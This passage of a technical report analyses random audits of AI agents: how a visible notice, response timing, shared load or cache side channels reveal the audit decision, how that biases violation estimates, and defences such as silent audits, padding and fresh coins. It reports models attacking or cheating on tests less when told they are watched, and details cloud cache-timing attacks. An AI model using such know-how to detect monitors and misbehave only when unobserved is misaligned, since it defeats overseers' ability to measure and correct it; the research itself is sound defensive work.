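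Only the first effect, a drop of 13.2 points, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. GPT-4o mini, an older model, showed a similar drop, 12.8 points. Two GLM models gave no useful comparison because the attacks almost never worked on them in the first place.

A larger run supports the result. Zhu and colleagues drew 4,000 episodes from all 560 combinations and ran the same schedule with and without a notice on the audited episodes. Of the 776 episodes that the coin selected for an audit, 54 had an attack only without the notice and 17 only with it, a net reduction of 4.8 percentage points. The effect is smaller here because most of the combinations rarely lead to an attack.

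The condition also made attacks less successful. With the notice hidden, attacks succeeded 83.1% of the time when the injected text set no condition and 67.6% when it did. The difference is approximate because the two rates come from separate runs. Still, the attacker seems to have lost at least as much by complicating the request as it gained in caution during audits.

The timing cue had a smaller effect of 6.6 points, which could be due to chance. The test could reliably detect only effects of about 11 points or more, so it rules out a timing effect much larger than the notice's effect, but not a moderate one. In a further run of 500 episodes with live audits, the attack rate was 68.0% without an audit and 64.8% with one. This difference was also in the expected direction but not significant.

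When asked directly, GPT-4.1 mini correctly interpreted a microsecond timestamp gap in 29 of 30 trials. Using time unprompted seems to be harder for language models. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell when earlier information had become too old to trust. Even with timestamps on every message, no model agreed with human judgments more than 65% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This is only loose evidence about audits, because the task requires a sense of how fast the world changes and comparing two delays does not.

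These tests probably understate what current agents could do. In the timing test, the model was given the delay as a number and didn't have to find or measure anything. Zhu and colleagues chose not to write an injection that makes an agent secretly collect timings, because attackers could reuse it. The only adversary that fully exploited the delay was a script written to do so. GPT-4.1 mini was also an old model by October 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches new GPT-4.1 series of language models for developers* (2025) covered its release in April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) covered its planned removal from ChatGPT in February 2026.

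Newer models can respond strongly to a notice of monitoring without an attacker's prompting. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Without a notice, the model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. It cheated on 8 when its instructions said that an AI reviewer would read the session, and on 6 when they said only that the session was recorded.

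A plain rule against the cheat that didn't mention an observer worked best, leaving one case of cheating. The model may therefore have been responding to a reminder of what was expected, though Ghosh says the data cannot distinguish this from an expectation of being caught. In a follow-up, the model also had a second channel that its instructions falsely described as unrecorded, but it did not move any of its cheating there.

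Telling agents that they will be monitored doesn't always deter misconduct. In the market experiments of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), such notices reduced collusion only marginally. In one setting, agents told that their reasoning would be monitored colluded significantly more.

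## What a leaked audit decision costs, and audit designs that prevent it

GPT-4.1 mini attacked somewhat less often when it could see an audit notice. Auditors use random audits partly to estimate how often an agent breaks the rules, and, as in the inspection game, that estimate comes out too low if the agent behaves better only during audits.

### How random audits estimate a violation rate

Suppose an auditor checks a random 20% of 1,000 episodes and finds 30 violations. Each audited episode stands for five, so the auditor divides 30 by 0.2 and estimates 150 violations overall, a rate of 15%. In symbols, let V be 1 if the agent attempts a violation in an episode and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be 1 if the audit coin selects that episode. The estimate for one episode is

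ĝ = VB/ε

which is 1/ε for a violation that the audit sees and 0 for everything else. If B is independent of V, the average of VB is ε times the average of V, and dividing by ε leaves the true rate. The auditor needs no theory of how the agent behaves, because the auditor controls the coin.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows how valuable random audits are when a language model grades other agents' work and makes mistakes. In its partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every agent's grades with the same error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points, because the grader made different mistakes on different agents' work. Adding a random audit kept the bias below 0.3 points. The audit rate can vary between episodes, as long as the auditor knows each episode's probability of being audited and fixes the rule beforehand.

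The proof requires the audit draw to be independent of the outcome. This holds automatically if the auditor draws after the agents have finished. If an agent is still working and can sense the draw, the outcome may depend on it.

### How large the bias can get

Let μ₀ be the probability that the agent attempts a violation in an unaudited episode, and μ₁ the probability in an audited one. The auditor sees only audited episodes, so the estimate averages μ₁. The true rate is εμ₁ + (1 − ε)μ₀. Subtracting one from the other gives the amount by which the audits undercount:

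bias = εμ₁ + (1 − ε)μ₀ − μ₁ = (1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁)

The difference μ₀ − μ₁ depends on what the agent can observe. Call everything it has observed before commit, together with its own random choices, its view. Views follow one probability distribution, P₀, in unaudited episodes and another, P₁, in audited ones. Audit distinguishability is the total-variation distance between the two:

D_A = the maximum, over all sets S of views, of P₀(S) − P₁(S)

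Calculating D_A means finding the observation whose probability the audit changes most. For example, if the monitor answers within 10 ms in 90% of unaudited episodes and 13% of audited ones, D_A is at least 0.77.

The agent decides whether to attempt a violation on the basis of its view, so the views that lead it to do so are themselves a set. That set has probability μ₀ without an audit and μ₁ with one, and the difference can't exceed the maximum over all sets. Therefore

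(1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁) ≤ (1 − ε)D_A

An agent reaches this limit if it attempts a violation exactly when its view is more probable without an audit than with one. Zhu and colleagues simulated the extreme case, D_A = 1, by showing a scripted agent the result of the coin flip that decided each audit. With an audit rate of 20%, the agent attempted violations in 79.2% of 500 episodes. The audits found no violations, and the auditor's 95% upper bound on the violation rate was 6.1%.

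For the estimate to be unbiased whatever the agent does, D_A has to be 0, meaning that nothing the agent observes before commit may depend on the coin. Zhu and colleagues call this condition pre-commit noninterference and prove that it is necessary and sufficient, assuming the audit affects the violation only through the agent's observations. An audit that locked a file and thereby stopped it from being sent would break that assumption. If an agent misbehaves more during audits, the estimate comes out too high, so it doesn't make the auditor overconfident.

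Small leaks add up over an episode. If each step has a 5% chance of revealing the coin outright and otherwise reveals nothing, D_A after 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

### When the 95% bound stops holding

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on all 560 combinations of task and attack, using the injection that depended on the visible notice. The violation rate was 0.221 without an audit (μ₀) and 0.146 with one (μ₁). Because the notice fully reveals the audit decision, a fully strategic agent could have caused a bias of up to 0.8 at an audit rate of 20%. The bias for this model was 0.8 × (0.221 − 0.146) = 0.060. Its true violation rate was 20.6%, while the audits would show 14.6% on average.

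Auditors usually also report an upper bound, a figure that should be above the true rate with 95% confidence. With few episodes, the margin between the estimate and the bound is wide enough to cover the bias. As data accumulates, the margin shrinks but the bias doesn't, so the bound eventually falls below the true rate.

The margin comes from the variance of ĝ. Writing p̄ for the true rate, ĝ² equals 1/ε² with probability εp̄, so the variance is p̄/ε − p̄². The margin after n episodes is then roughly

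uₙ ≈ √(2p̄(1/ε − p̄) ln(1/α) / n)

where α is 0.05 for a 95% bound. Setting this equal to the bias and solving for n gives the failure point:

n* ≈ 2p̄(1/ε − p̄) ln(1/α) / [(1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁)]²

With the measured values, this is 2 × 0.206 × 4.794 × 2.996 / 0.060², or about 1,640 episodes. Zhu and colleagues got 1,607 from a fuller calculation, with a 95% interval from 900 to 3,500, which is wide because the failure point depends on the square of a small, uncertain difference. They also simulated 400 sets of 4,000 episodes, drawn at random from the recorded results. The upper bound was above the unaudited violation rate in 0.7% of these simulations when the notice was visible, compared with 99.3% when the audits were silent.

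### The live run

The 4,000-episode run described in the previous section tested this. The benchmark checked every episode for violations, so it measured the actual violation rate, while the auditor's calculation used only the audited episodes. With the notice visible, the calculation gave an upper bound of 0.190, but the actual rate was 0.205. The bound first fell below the actual rate at episode 2,206 and stayed below it from episode 2,687 onward. On the same schedule without the notice, the bound stayed above the actual rate throughout and ended at 0.245, against an actual rate of 0.217.

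Checking the bound after every episode doesn't explain the failure, because Zhu and colleagues used a bound that stays valid however often the auditor checks it, provided the coin is secret. Ordinary confidence intervals do become unreliable under repeated checking. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed 95% intervals after each of 3,000 episodes, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs.

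Zhu and colleagues had registered a main test at 3,000 episodes, which required the bound to stay below the actual rate for 200 episodes in a row. At 3,000 episodes, it had done so for 181. After seeing that result, they extended the run to 4,000 episodes, an option listed in the plan. They afterwards switched to a different formula for the bound because the planned one estimated a slightly different quantity. The switch matters little, since the lasting failure starts at episode 2,818 under the planned formula and 2,687 under the new one. The result agrees with the theory, but it comes from one run of one model with a written notice.

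No live run has yet produced the same failure through timing. When the model got a reported delay as its cue, the bound after 500 episodes was 80.3% and the actual rate was 67.4%, so the bound held. With the small difference in behaviour seen there, the bound would take around 30,000 episodes to fail. In simulations based on the measured delays, a scripted attacker made full use of the timestamps. The auditor certified a rate of at most 12% when the true rate was 48%, and the bound failed in all 200 simulations.

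### Why more auditing can bring the failure forward

The obvious response to a biased audit is to audit more. That does reduce the bias, but it reduces the margin faster. These are the figures for GPT-4.1 mini with the visible notice:

| Audit rate | Bias | Margin at 4,000 episodes | Failure point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.071 | 0.080 | about 4,900 episodes |
| 20% | 0.060 | 0.036 | about 1,600 episodes |
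| 50% | 0.038 | 0.021 | about 1,500 episodes |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% cuts the bias by about a sixth and more than halves the margin. The auditor's estimate gets closer to the truth, but the auditor also becomes confident in a wrong bound much sooner. The formula depends on the audit rate ε through (1/ε − p̄)/(1 − ε)², which falls until ε reaches about 0.35 for this violation rate and then rises, so more auditing beyond that point delays the failure again. Against an agent that fully exploits a perfect signal, keeping the bias to 5 percentage points would require an audit rate of 95%.

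A more cautious statistical method can hide the problem for a while. Zhu and colleagues found that a tighter bound failed in 95% of simulations, while a looser one never failed within 4,000 simulated episodes, even though the bias was the same in both cases.

An auditor who can guarantee that D_A is at most δ can make the bound valid again by adding (1 − ε)δ to it. No method that relies on audited results alone can do better, because two agents can behave identically in audits and still differ by δ outside them. The guarantee has to come from the design of the audit, because a classifier trained to spot audits gives only a lower bound on D_A.

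### The leak through a shared load

The leaks calculated for a shared machine in the previous section follow from a short derivation by Zhu and colleagues. If M episodes run at the same time, every audit adds the same amount of work, and the agent can read the total work before it commits, then the agent can work out how many of the M episodes have an audit.

Let X be the number of audits among the other M − 1 episodes. It follows the binomial distribution Bin(M − 1, ε). If the agent's own episode has no audit, the agent sees X, and if it has one, the agent sees X + 1. D_A is therefore the total-variation distance between a distribution and the same distribution shifted by one:

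D_A = ½ Σ |P(X = k) − P(X = k − 1)|

Each term in the sum is the size of the step between two neighbouring bars of the distribution's histogram. A binomial histogram rises from zero to its highest bar and then falls back to zero, so the upward steps add up to the height of that bar, and so do the downward steps. The leak is half the total, which is the largest probability in Bin(M − 1, ε).

At an audit rate of 20% and M = 2, there is one other episode, which is most likely unaudited, with probability 0.80. With M = 5, the largest probability for any number of audits among the other four episodes is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. For large M, the leak is close to 1/√(2π(M − 1)ε(1 − ε)). Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 simultaneous episodes, and reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 10,000, so adding more agents to a machine is an inefficient way to hide audits. Noise in the agent's reading of the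 load can only lower the leak.

Cover load can close this channel by adding work so that the total doesn't depend on which episodes are audited. In its simplest form, the machine does the audit's work in every episode and discards most of the results, which gives up whatever computation the auditor hoped to save by sampling. Auditing exactly four of every twenty episodes would take less computation. Each episode would still have a 20% chance of being audited, and the total would always be four audits' worth of work. But the draws would no longer be independent, so the auditor would need a different formula for the margin, and an agent that learned about its neighbours' audits would also learn something about its own. This design would also fail if some audits took more work than others. The alternatives are to separate the hardware or to audit after commit.

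### Auditing after commit

If the audit starts only after the action has taken effect, the agent can't observe it before acting, so D_A is 0 for that action. OpenAI's after-session review of its coding agents would therefore stay safe from this leak even if it covered only a random sample of sessions.

A late audit can't stop the action it checks. It also can't be used in the cases listed at the start, such as when the auditor isn't allowed to store the data the check needs. In a long episode, each action needs its own coin flip. If one flip decides whether to audit several actions, the agent may notice the audit of the first and adjust the rest.

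### Silent audits

Checks that must run before commit can be silent. In the live run, the silent version was identical to the failed one except that it omitted the notice, and its bound held. Sampling silently also reduced precision only slightly. In the simulations, the margin was at most about 1.25 times as wide as the margin from judging every episode in a run one-fifth as long, which takes the same number of judgments.

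Those tests kept the notice out of the text, but it is harder to prevent the audit from affecting the timing, as the monitor's 6.8 ms delay illustrates. The audit could run in parallel so that the action doesn't wait for it, but on a shared machine this brings back the load channel. A pre-commit audit that is silent in the strict sense therefore needs either its own hardware or a load that doesn't depend on the coin.

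### A fresh coin for every call

An agent that learns the audit coin early in an episode can use it for the rest of the episode. The monitor can prevent this by flipping a new coin for each tool call it checks. A call's delay still reveals its coin, but only after the call has committed, and the next call has a new coin. Against the scripted timing attacker, this kept the bound valid without hiding the delays, even when the attacker could average 100,000 timings.

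The agent must not be able to change the action while the monitor is checking it. A program running on the same machine might sense the check partway through, so the monitor should take a fixed copy of the whole action before it draws the coin. Fresh coins don't stop leaks through the shared load, which depends on every coin in the batch.

There is also a statistical drawback. The audits now estimate the share of calls that are violations, and the agent can lower that share by making more harmless calls. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, 30% of episodes contained one violating call, and the agent added 99 harmless calls to each of those episodes. An auditor who assumed five calls per episode and multiplied the per-call bound by five would certify that at most 5.8% of episodes contained a violation.

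Multiplying by the actual average number of calls avoids this. In the simulation, that average was 30.7 and the resulting bound was 35.4%, above the true rate of 30%. Harmless calls raise the average and lower the per-call rate by the same factor, so they cancel out. The method overstates the rate when one violation takes several calls, because it counts each of them. On the live run's silent episodes, it would inflate the rate at least 1.7-fold, turning 22% into about 37%. An auditor can also limit the number of calls and count any episode that reaches the limit as a violation. With a limit of 20, the simulated bound was 67.4%, which is a poor estimate but would at least let the auditor see that something was odd.

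### Decoy prompts and secret schedules

Some monitors ask the user for permission before an action goes ahead. If the question appears only during audits, it reveals the audit decision. The monitor can instead show the question as a decoy, at random and independently of the audit coin, and silently record the audit's result whenever the coin selects an audit. When Zhu and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4.1 mini's measured behaviour, the bound held in every simulation, whether the decoys appeared in 25%, 50% or all of the episodes, compared with 7% of simulations when the question appeared only during audits.

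Decoys also reduced the attack rate because the model encountered more signs of being watched, so the estimate applies only while the decoys stay in place. They also interrupt users, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the effect of these interruptions. A decoy hides only the prompt, so if a real audit takes longer than a decoy, the timing still distinguishes them.

Many auditors would like to check risky-looking actions more often than routine ones. If a fixed rule decides when to audit based on the agent's past behaviour, an agent that knows the rule can work out the decision. Auditors can prevent this by combining the rule with a secret key that generates random-looking draws at the intended rates. In a simulation with audit rates between 10% and 60%, the bound always held under a keyed rule and never under a predictable one. The key must then stay secret, which is a good reason to keep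 it off the machine that the agent uses.

### Padding to a fixed time

Padding holds every response until a set time has passed, so that fast and slow checks appear to take equally long. Zhu and colleagues set this time to 91.85 ms, well above the slowest of 3,000 audited runs. In a further 1,000 pairs, no run took longer. If runs that finish in time reveal nothing, D_A was at most 0.044 on the six action sequences they tested.

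Padding was much more effective before the action committed than after. An earlier version padded after the commit, when the tool had already written its timestamp, and D_A was still about 0.51. Padding before the commit gave a D_A of 0.07, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.14. The remaining average shift was at most about 3 microseconds, compared with variation of 21 microseconds. If the shift is 3 microseconds, averaging 100 readings would raise D_A to 0.53, and averaging 1,000 would raise it to 0.98.

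*Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015) describes one way padding can leave such a trace. A program that waits by repeatedly checking the clock can stop only at a check, so its finishing time still depends slightly on when it began to wait. This effect matters mainly for very short, finely tuned padding, so it may not be the cause here. The audit may also leave the cache or another part of the machine in a different state.

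Padding failed completely when the agent could enlarge the audit's work. Enough extra reading pushes the audit past the time limit, while the ordinary check, which examines only the data that an action depends on, still finishes in time. With even more reading, both checks run over and the original delays become visible again.

A padding limit that grows with the number of items read worked better, until Zhu and colleagues made the items larger. A limit that took total size into account was overrun once in 2,000 runs, but it was tuned to one quiet machine. When both of that machine's cores were fully busy, between 85 and 99 of every 100 audited runs overran a limit based on the number of items. For an auditor to rely on a padding limit, it has to be a maximum running time proven from the audit's code, with a cap on how much the agent may read.

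The auditor should also count every overrun as a violation. If it discards overruns instead, an agent can deliberately slow down the episodes in which it plans a violation and so remove them from the statistics. When overruns count as violations, an agent can't lower its measured violation rate by slowing down, though it can still raise it.

Padding raised the typical response time from about 7 ms to 92 ms. Users of an agent that takes several seconds per step wouldn't notice the added delay, but if the audit used a language model, padding would make every step wait as long as the slowest review. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that waiting in a busy loop is also very wasteful and suggests running another process during the wait. On a machine shared with the agent, that process would have to be chosen carefully, because padding controls only when the response arrives. A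 program that can detect contention might still distinguish an audit that is reading memory from a processor that is waiting or doing something else.

### Predictive mitigation

A fixed limit has to cover the slowest case from the beginning. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposed a limit that adapts. The system releases its outputs on a predicted schedule, so their timing reveals almost nothing while the predictions hold. When an output isn't ready in time, the system switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling the predicted time. Each miss leaks a little information, but after a limited number of doublings the schedule is slow enough for every output.

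Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended this to services that answer requests. For N requests of R types, with a longest possible running time T, the leak in bits is at most

log₂(N + 1) × [(R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1]

where l is the number of missed predictions allowed for one type before misses on other types slow it down too. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests. On a real web page with seven request types, this came to less than 850 bits over 100,000 requests, and pages took about 30% longer to load. A stricter setting with two types leaked less but almost tripled the loading time.

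That is 0.0085 bits per request, which could still matter because an audit coin contains very little information. Zhu and colleagues convert information to distinguishability with the bound D_A ≤ √(I / (2ε(1 − ε))), where I is in nats (a bit is about 0.69 nats). If each request had its own coin, the audit rate ε were 20% and the whole leak concerned the coins, the average D_A could be as high as 0.14. The worst-case bias would then be about 11 percentage points, too much for certifying a violation rate of a few percent.

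A defence that works well on average can also leave some cases with almost no protection. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which website a browser was loading. Under predictive mitigation, the right site was among the attacker's top three guesses only 10.7% of the time on average, but more than 90% of the time for nearly 9% of the sites. The sites at risk had loading times close to a point where the defence's schedule doubles, and some were easier to identify than with no defence.

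An agent that can lengthen its own audit could try to reach such a point. Doubling the limit after each overrun should reduce the damage compared with a fixed limit, since each overrun makes the next one harder to cause. It also slows every later response, so a hostile agent could degrade the service even when it could no longer tell whether it was being audited.

### Coarser timestamps and release on clock ticks

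Another approach is to leave the delays alone and make the reported times less precise. If tools report times only to the nearest second, a 10 ms difference changes the reported second about once in a hundred readings. Zhu and colleagues tested one-second timestamps together with padding and found that D_A was no more than 0.063 for a single reading. This limit reflects their sample size more than any visible leak. Allowing for a D_A that high would add 0.05 to the certified rate, making the bound nearly useless for violations rarer than about 5%. They didn't test how the leak adds up over many readings.

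Releasing actions on clock ticks gives a firmer guarantee. The monitor holds each action until the next tick of a slow clock, and the tool records the time of the tick. An audited action then gets the same timestamp it would have had without the audit, unless the work runs past the tick. None of 1,000 audited and 1,000 unaudited runs overran, which limits the overrun rate to 0.37% for each and D_A to 0.0074. The allowance added to the certified rate would be only 0.006. Waiting for the tick adds a delay on top of the padding, which can be as short as 10 ms. A cap on reading is still necessary to stop the agent from causing overruns.

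Zhu and colleagues calculated this result from recorded runs and haven't deployed the design. The result also assumes that the timestamps are the agent's only clock. An agent that can run code has other clocks. If it shares a processor or memory with the monitor, it can time its own work while the audit is still running, before the tick arrives.

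## Cache timing between tenants of a public cloud

Security researchers have measured how much a program can learn by timing its own memory reads in public clouds, where customers (tenants) who have no reason to trust each other share servers.

### Cache sets and evictions

A cache holds copies of memory in small blocks called lines, usually 64 bytes each. Searching the whole cache at every read would take too long, so the cache is divided into many small sets, and a line's address determines its set. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) examines a common Intel server chip. The chip's last-level cache, the outermost one, which all the cores share, has 57,344 sets of 11 lines each, or 38.5 MB in total.

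When a set is full and a new line arrives, the cache evicts an old one, whichever program it belongs to. A virtual machine or a container (a lighter kind of isolation that doesn't simulate a whole computer) prevents its neighbours from reading its memory, but its lines still compete with theirs for the same 11 places.

Suppose a program fills one cache set with its own data and reads that data again a moment later. If every read is fast, probably no other program has used the set in the meantime, whereas a slow read probably means another program has pushed a line out. The timing doesn't reveal the other program's data, but it indicates that something used an address belonging to that set, and roughly when.

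That can be enough to reveal a secret. Many programs run one piece of code when a secret bit is 1 and another when it is 0. The two pieces have different addresses and usually fall into different cache sets, so the pattern of evictions depends on the bits.

Customers still compete for the last-level cache, but cloud providers have closed some easier ways for one customer to observe another. They generally don't let two customers use a core at the same time. They also no longer merge identical memory pages belonging to different customers, a practice that once let one customer check directly whether another had loaded a page.

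### The Cloud Run experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested this on Cloud Run, a Google service that runs customers' containers on demand. They controlled both the attacking container and the victim, but not the other customers' programs on the same servers. The victim produced digital signatures with an outdated version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Each signature needs a new secret number, called a nonce, which was 571 bits long in this test. Anyone who learns enough nonce bits from several signatures can calculate the signing key.

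The signing code handles one bit of the nonce about every 4.85 microseconds. It performs the same operations for a 0 as for a 1, so the total time does not depend on the bits' values. However, the code for the two cases is in different places, and for one of the two values the processor fetches a particular cache line a second time, halfway through the step. Holding the finished signature until a fixed time would not hide the second fetch.

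Noise from other customers was a serious obstacle. Background activity touched an average cache set 11.5 times per millisecond on Cloud Run, compared with 0.29 times on a quiet laboratory machine, and the attack was hardly any easier between 3 and 5 a.m. To watch a set, an attacker must first find addresses of its own that map to that set. Existing methods of finding them succeeded at least 97% of the time on the quiet machine but only 3% to 56% of the time on Cloud Run. The best of these methods would have needed an estimated 14.6 hours to cover the whole cache, but Cloud Run cuts off a request after an hour at most. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that took 2.4 minutes. It was also more reliable, because a shorter measurement leaves less time for other programs to interfere.

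The attacker then had to find the cache set that the signing code used. Counting accesses didn't work well because the totals could be close. In one 100-microsecond sample, the right set had 50 accesses and a comparison set had 48. But the signing code's accesses came at regular intervals, unlike the background accesses, so the attacker searched for that rhythm. When the attacker knew where the code sat within its page of memory, there were only 896 sets to search, and the search found the right one in 94.1% of attempts, after an average of 6.1 seconds. Searching all the sets took about three minutes and succeeded in 73.9% of attempts.

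In the full test, the attacker found a signal in 47 of 52 pairs of containers and recorded ten signatures from each. The attacker recovered a median of 81% of the nonce bits, and 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The average was 68%, so some recordings must have gone much worse than the typical one. The whole attack took 19 seconds on average once the two containers were on the same server.

These results show that heavy noise from other tenants doesn't reliably hide a program's cache use. But the conditions favoured the attacker, which knew the library's code, could request signatures at any time, and targeted a version of OpenSSL with a known weakness.

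### Getting onto the right server

The 19 seconds do not include the search for the victim's server, which Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied in *Everywhere All at Once*. They tried to get their own containers onto the same servers as those of two victim accounts in each of three American data centres. Simply launching 4,800 containers failed completely in four of the six cases, because Cloud Run tends to place different customers on different servers.

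The researchers then worked out how Cloud Run spreads busy services over additional servers and used that behaviour to spread their own containers. The attacker always shared a server with at least one victim container. When the victim ran 100 containers of the default size, the attacker shared servers with between 61% and 100% of them, depending on the account and the data centre. Each attempt cost an estimated $23 to $27. In a newer version of Cloud Run's environment, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines, the range was 41% to 97%. Google classified the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

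Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in their retrospective, *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, that cloud providers "remain skeptical" about such attacks because they doubt that an attacker can reach the right server and overcome the noise there. The Cloud Run experiments showed that an attacker can do both on one service, against one vulnerable program, but they provide less evidence about attacks on well-written modern code.

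*The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes the protections in EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. Customers never use the same core at the same time, so they don't compete for its inner caches. On some cheaper machines they may take turns on a core, and the system clears what the previous customer left behind. Amazon acknowledges that some sizes of virtual machine can share the last-level cache, though not the same lines at the same time. Customers can avoid this by renting a machine large enough to fill a processor. Zhao and colleagues believe their techniques would work on any Intel server with the same cache design, but they tested only Google's cloud.

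### Rain: reading another customer's memory

Cache timing reveals which memory a program uses, but not what is in it. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues read the contents of another virtual machine's memory on Google's cloud. The attack, which they disclosed publicly in August 2025, combines two weaknesses that date from 2018.

Both involve processors working ahead on a guess to save time. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it loaded along the way can remain in the cache. L1TF, a flaw in older Intel processors, lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the innermost data cache of its core. Google and Amazon had responded by clearing that cache at critical moments and keeping different customers off the same core.

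This left a gap, because the hypervisor (the program that manages the virtual machines) also runs on the customer's core. Hertogh and colleagues found that a virtual machine could make one piece of hypervisor code load almost any memory the hypervisor could access. Such code, called a half-Spectre gadget, is harmless on its own because it loads a secret without revealing it. In their attack, one thread of the core triggered the gadget while the other used L1TF to read the loaded data.

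| | Google's cloud | Amazon's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at about one byte per second | about 50% | about 95% |
| Attacker could detect other virtual machines | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker could read data inside them | Yes | No |
| Response | Linux patch and address space isolation | Linux patch; customer memory was already isolated |

On Google's cloud, the attack recovered the private key of a web server in 25 of 28 runs. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. Nearly all of that time went to finding the key, and reading it took about 24 minutes. Hertogh and colleagues then ran the attack ten more times with the server under heavy cache, disk and network traffic. All ten runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

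Amazon's customers were protected because its hypervisor leaves their memory out of its own address space, the range of memory it can reach directly. The gadget could load only what was in that range, which on Google's cloud was the server's entire memory. Noise in the channel does not explain the difference, because the attack read memory more accurately on Amazon's cloud than on Google's. Google had an undisclosed defence that lowered the accuracy, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. Saidi, in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, confirms that the attack did not put customers' data at risk on Amazon's current systems.

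Both companies have since installed a Linux patch that removes the gadget. Google also introduced address space isolation, which lets the hypervisor reach sensitive memory only when needed. Hertogh and colleagues doubt that removing gadgets one at a time is enough, because Google had already tried in 2020 to remove every one it could find from the same hypervisor. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during months of testing. The tests ran with both companies' permission on servers with no other customers.

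The information that leaked on Amazon was "non-sensitive" for a cloud customer but might be sensitive for an auditor. The attack could detect that two other virtual machines were running. If an auditor started a new virtual machine for each audit, detecting that machine would reveal the audit coin. In Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025), *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, the attack also obtained some of the hypervisor's records about another virtual machine on Amazon, but not the data inside that machine.

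An attack as slow as *Rain* would usually finish too late to read the coin for a single episode. But if the auditor generates every draw from one secret key kept on the agent's server, an attacker could spend a day finding the key and then predict all future audits. *Rain* also required full control of a virtual machine and a modified operating system inside it, which an agent confined to an ordinary container wouldn't have.

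### How far the comparison with audits goes

None of these studies targeted a monitor, so their implications for audits are inferred. An agent would in some ways have an easier task than the attacker on Cloud Run. If the operator has already put the agent and the monitor on one server, the agent doesn't have to search a data centre. It may also be able to trigger the monitor, much as the attacker requested signatures, because a monitor that checks tool calls runs whenever the agent makes one. Unless a separate coin flip decides whether each call is audited, the agent can also take measurements over many harmless calls before it does anything else.

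The agent also needs much less information than the attacker, because it only needs to know whether a check is running, while the attacker needed hundreds of bits in the right order. Part of the Cloud Run attack resembles the agent's problem. A classifier had to tell from half a millisecond of cache activity whether a cache set was the one used by the signing code. It missed 1.02% of the recordings from the right set and raised a false alarm on 0.01% of the others. If a monitor's activity were as easy to recognise, audit distinguishability (D_A) would be about 0.99.

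That figure is probably too pessimistic for most audits. Zhao and colleagues had more than 120,000 labelled recordings, including 2,266 from the right set, and they knew what rhythm to expect. An agent normally doesn't learn which of its past episodes were audited, so it has no labels to train on. It could get them by running its own copy of the monitor, if the code is public, or from audits that have visible consequences later. Even a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would raise about six false alarms in a scan of all 57,344 sets.

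Not knowing the monitor's code would therefore slow an agent down, but an auditor shouldn't depend on that for protection. Many monitors use public libraries, and there are good reasons to publish a monitor's design. Even without knowing the code, an agent might notice a monitor that reads a lot of data, because it disturbs so much of the cache.

How easily an agent could detect its monitor this way depends on what else the server is running. As a rough estimate, a monitor that read one megabyte, or 16,384 lines, in a millisecond would add about 0.29 accesses to an average set. That would raise the activity in that millisecond by only 2.5% on the Cloud Run servers but double it on the quiet laboratory machine. If background accesses arrive at random, the averaging formula given earlier implies that the agent would need roughly 2,200 readings for about 98% accuracy on the busy server and fewer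 than 100 on the quiet one. A server that runs only one agent and its monitor is likely to be closer to the quiet machine, so moving an audit from a crowded cloud server to a private one could make it easier to detect, unless the agent and the monitor are also separated from each other.

A backup, a software update or the audit of another agent might also read a lot of memory and look like a check. Even with frequent false alarms, an agent can still gain by violating the rules when it sees nothing suspicious. In the earlier inspection game, with a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and an audit rate of 20%, suppose that the agent notices 95% of audits and mistakes 30% of unaudited episodes for audits. It sees nothing suspicious in 57% of all episodes, and the chance of an audit in those is only 1.8%. The expected penalty for a violation in those episodes is 0.18, which is less than the gain of 1.

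A false alarm only makes the agent behave well when it isn't being audited. To deter violations again in this example, false alarms would have to occur in about 89% of unaudited episodes. Making the audits harder to notice would be more effective. With false alarms still at 30%, the agent would no longer gain from violations once it missed about 31% of audits.

An agent is also easier to watch than a cloud customer. Customers can run whatever they like on a rented machine, and the provider normally doesn't read their code, whereas an agent's operator can record every command and program the agent writes. Code that repeatedly times memory reads would look out of place in a calendar task, though less so in a task about improving a program's performance. The monitor would have to recognise such code before it ran, because the provider's systems didn't detect *Rain* from its effects on the hardware.

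These measurements apply only to the part of a monitor that runs on the same processor as the agent. A classifier like the one in Zhu and colleagues' e-mail experiment runs entirely on that processor. A monitor that is a large language model usually runs mostly on a GPU, so an agent measuring the processor's cache would mainly detect the monitor preparing the input and handling the result.

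## Two programs on one GPU

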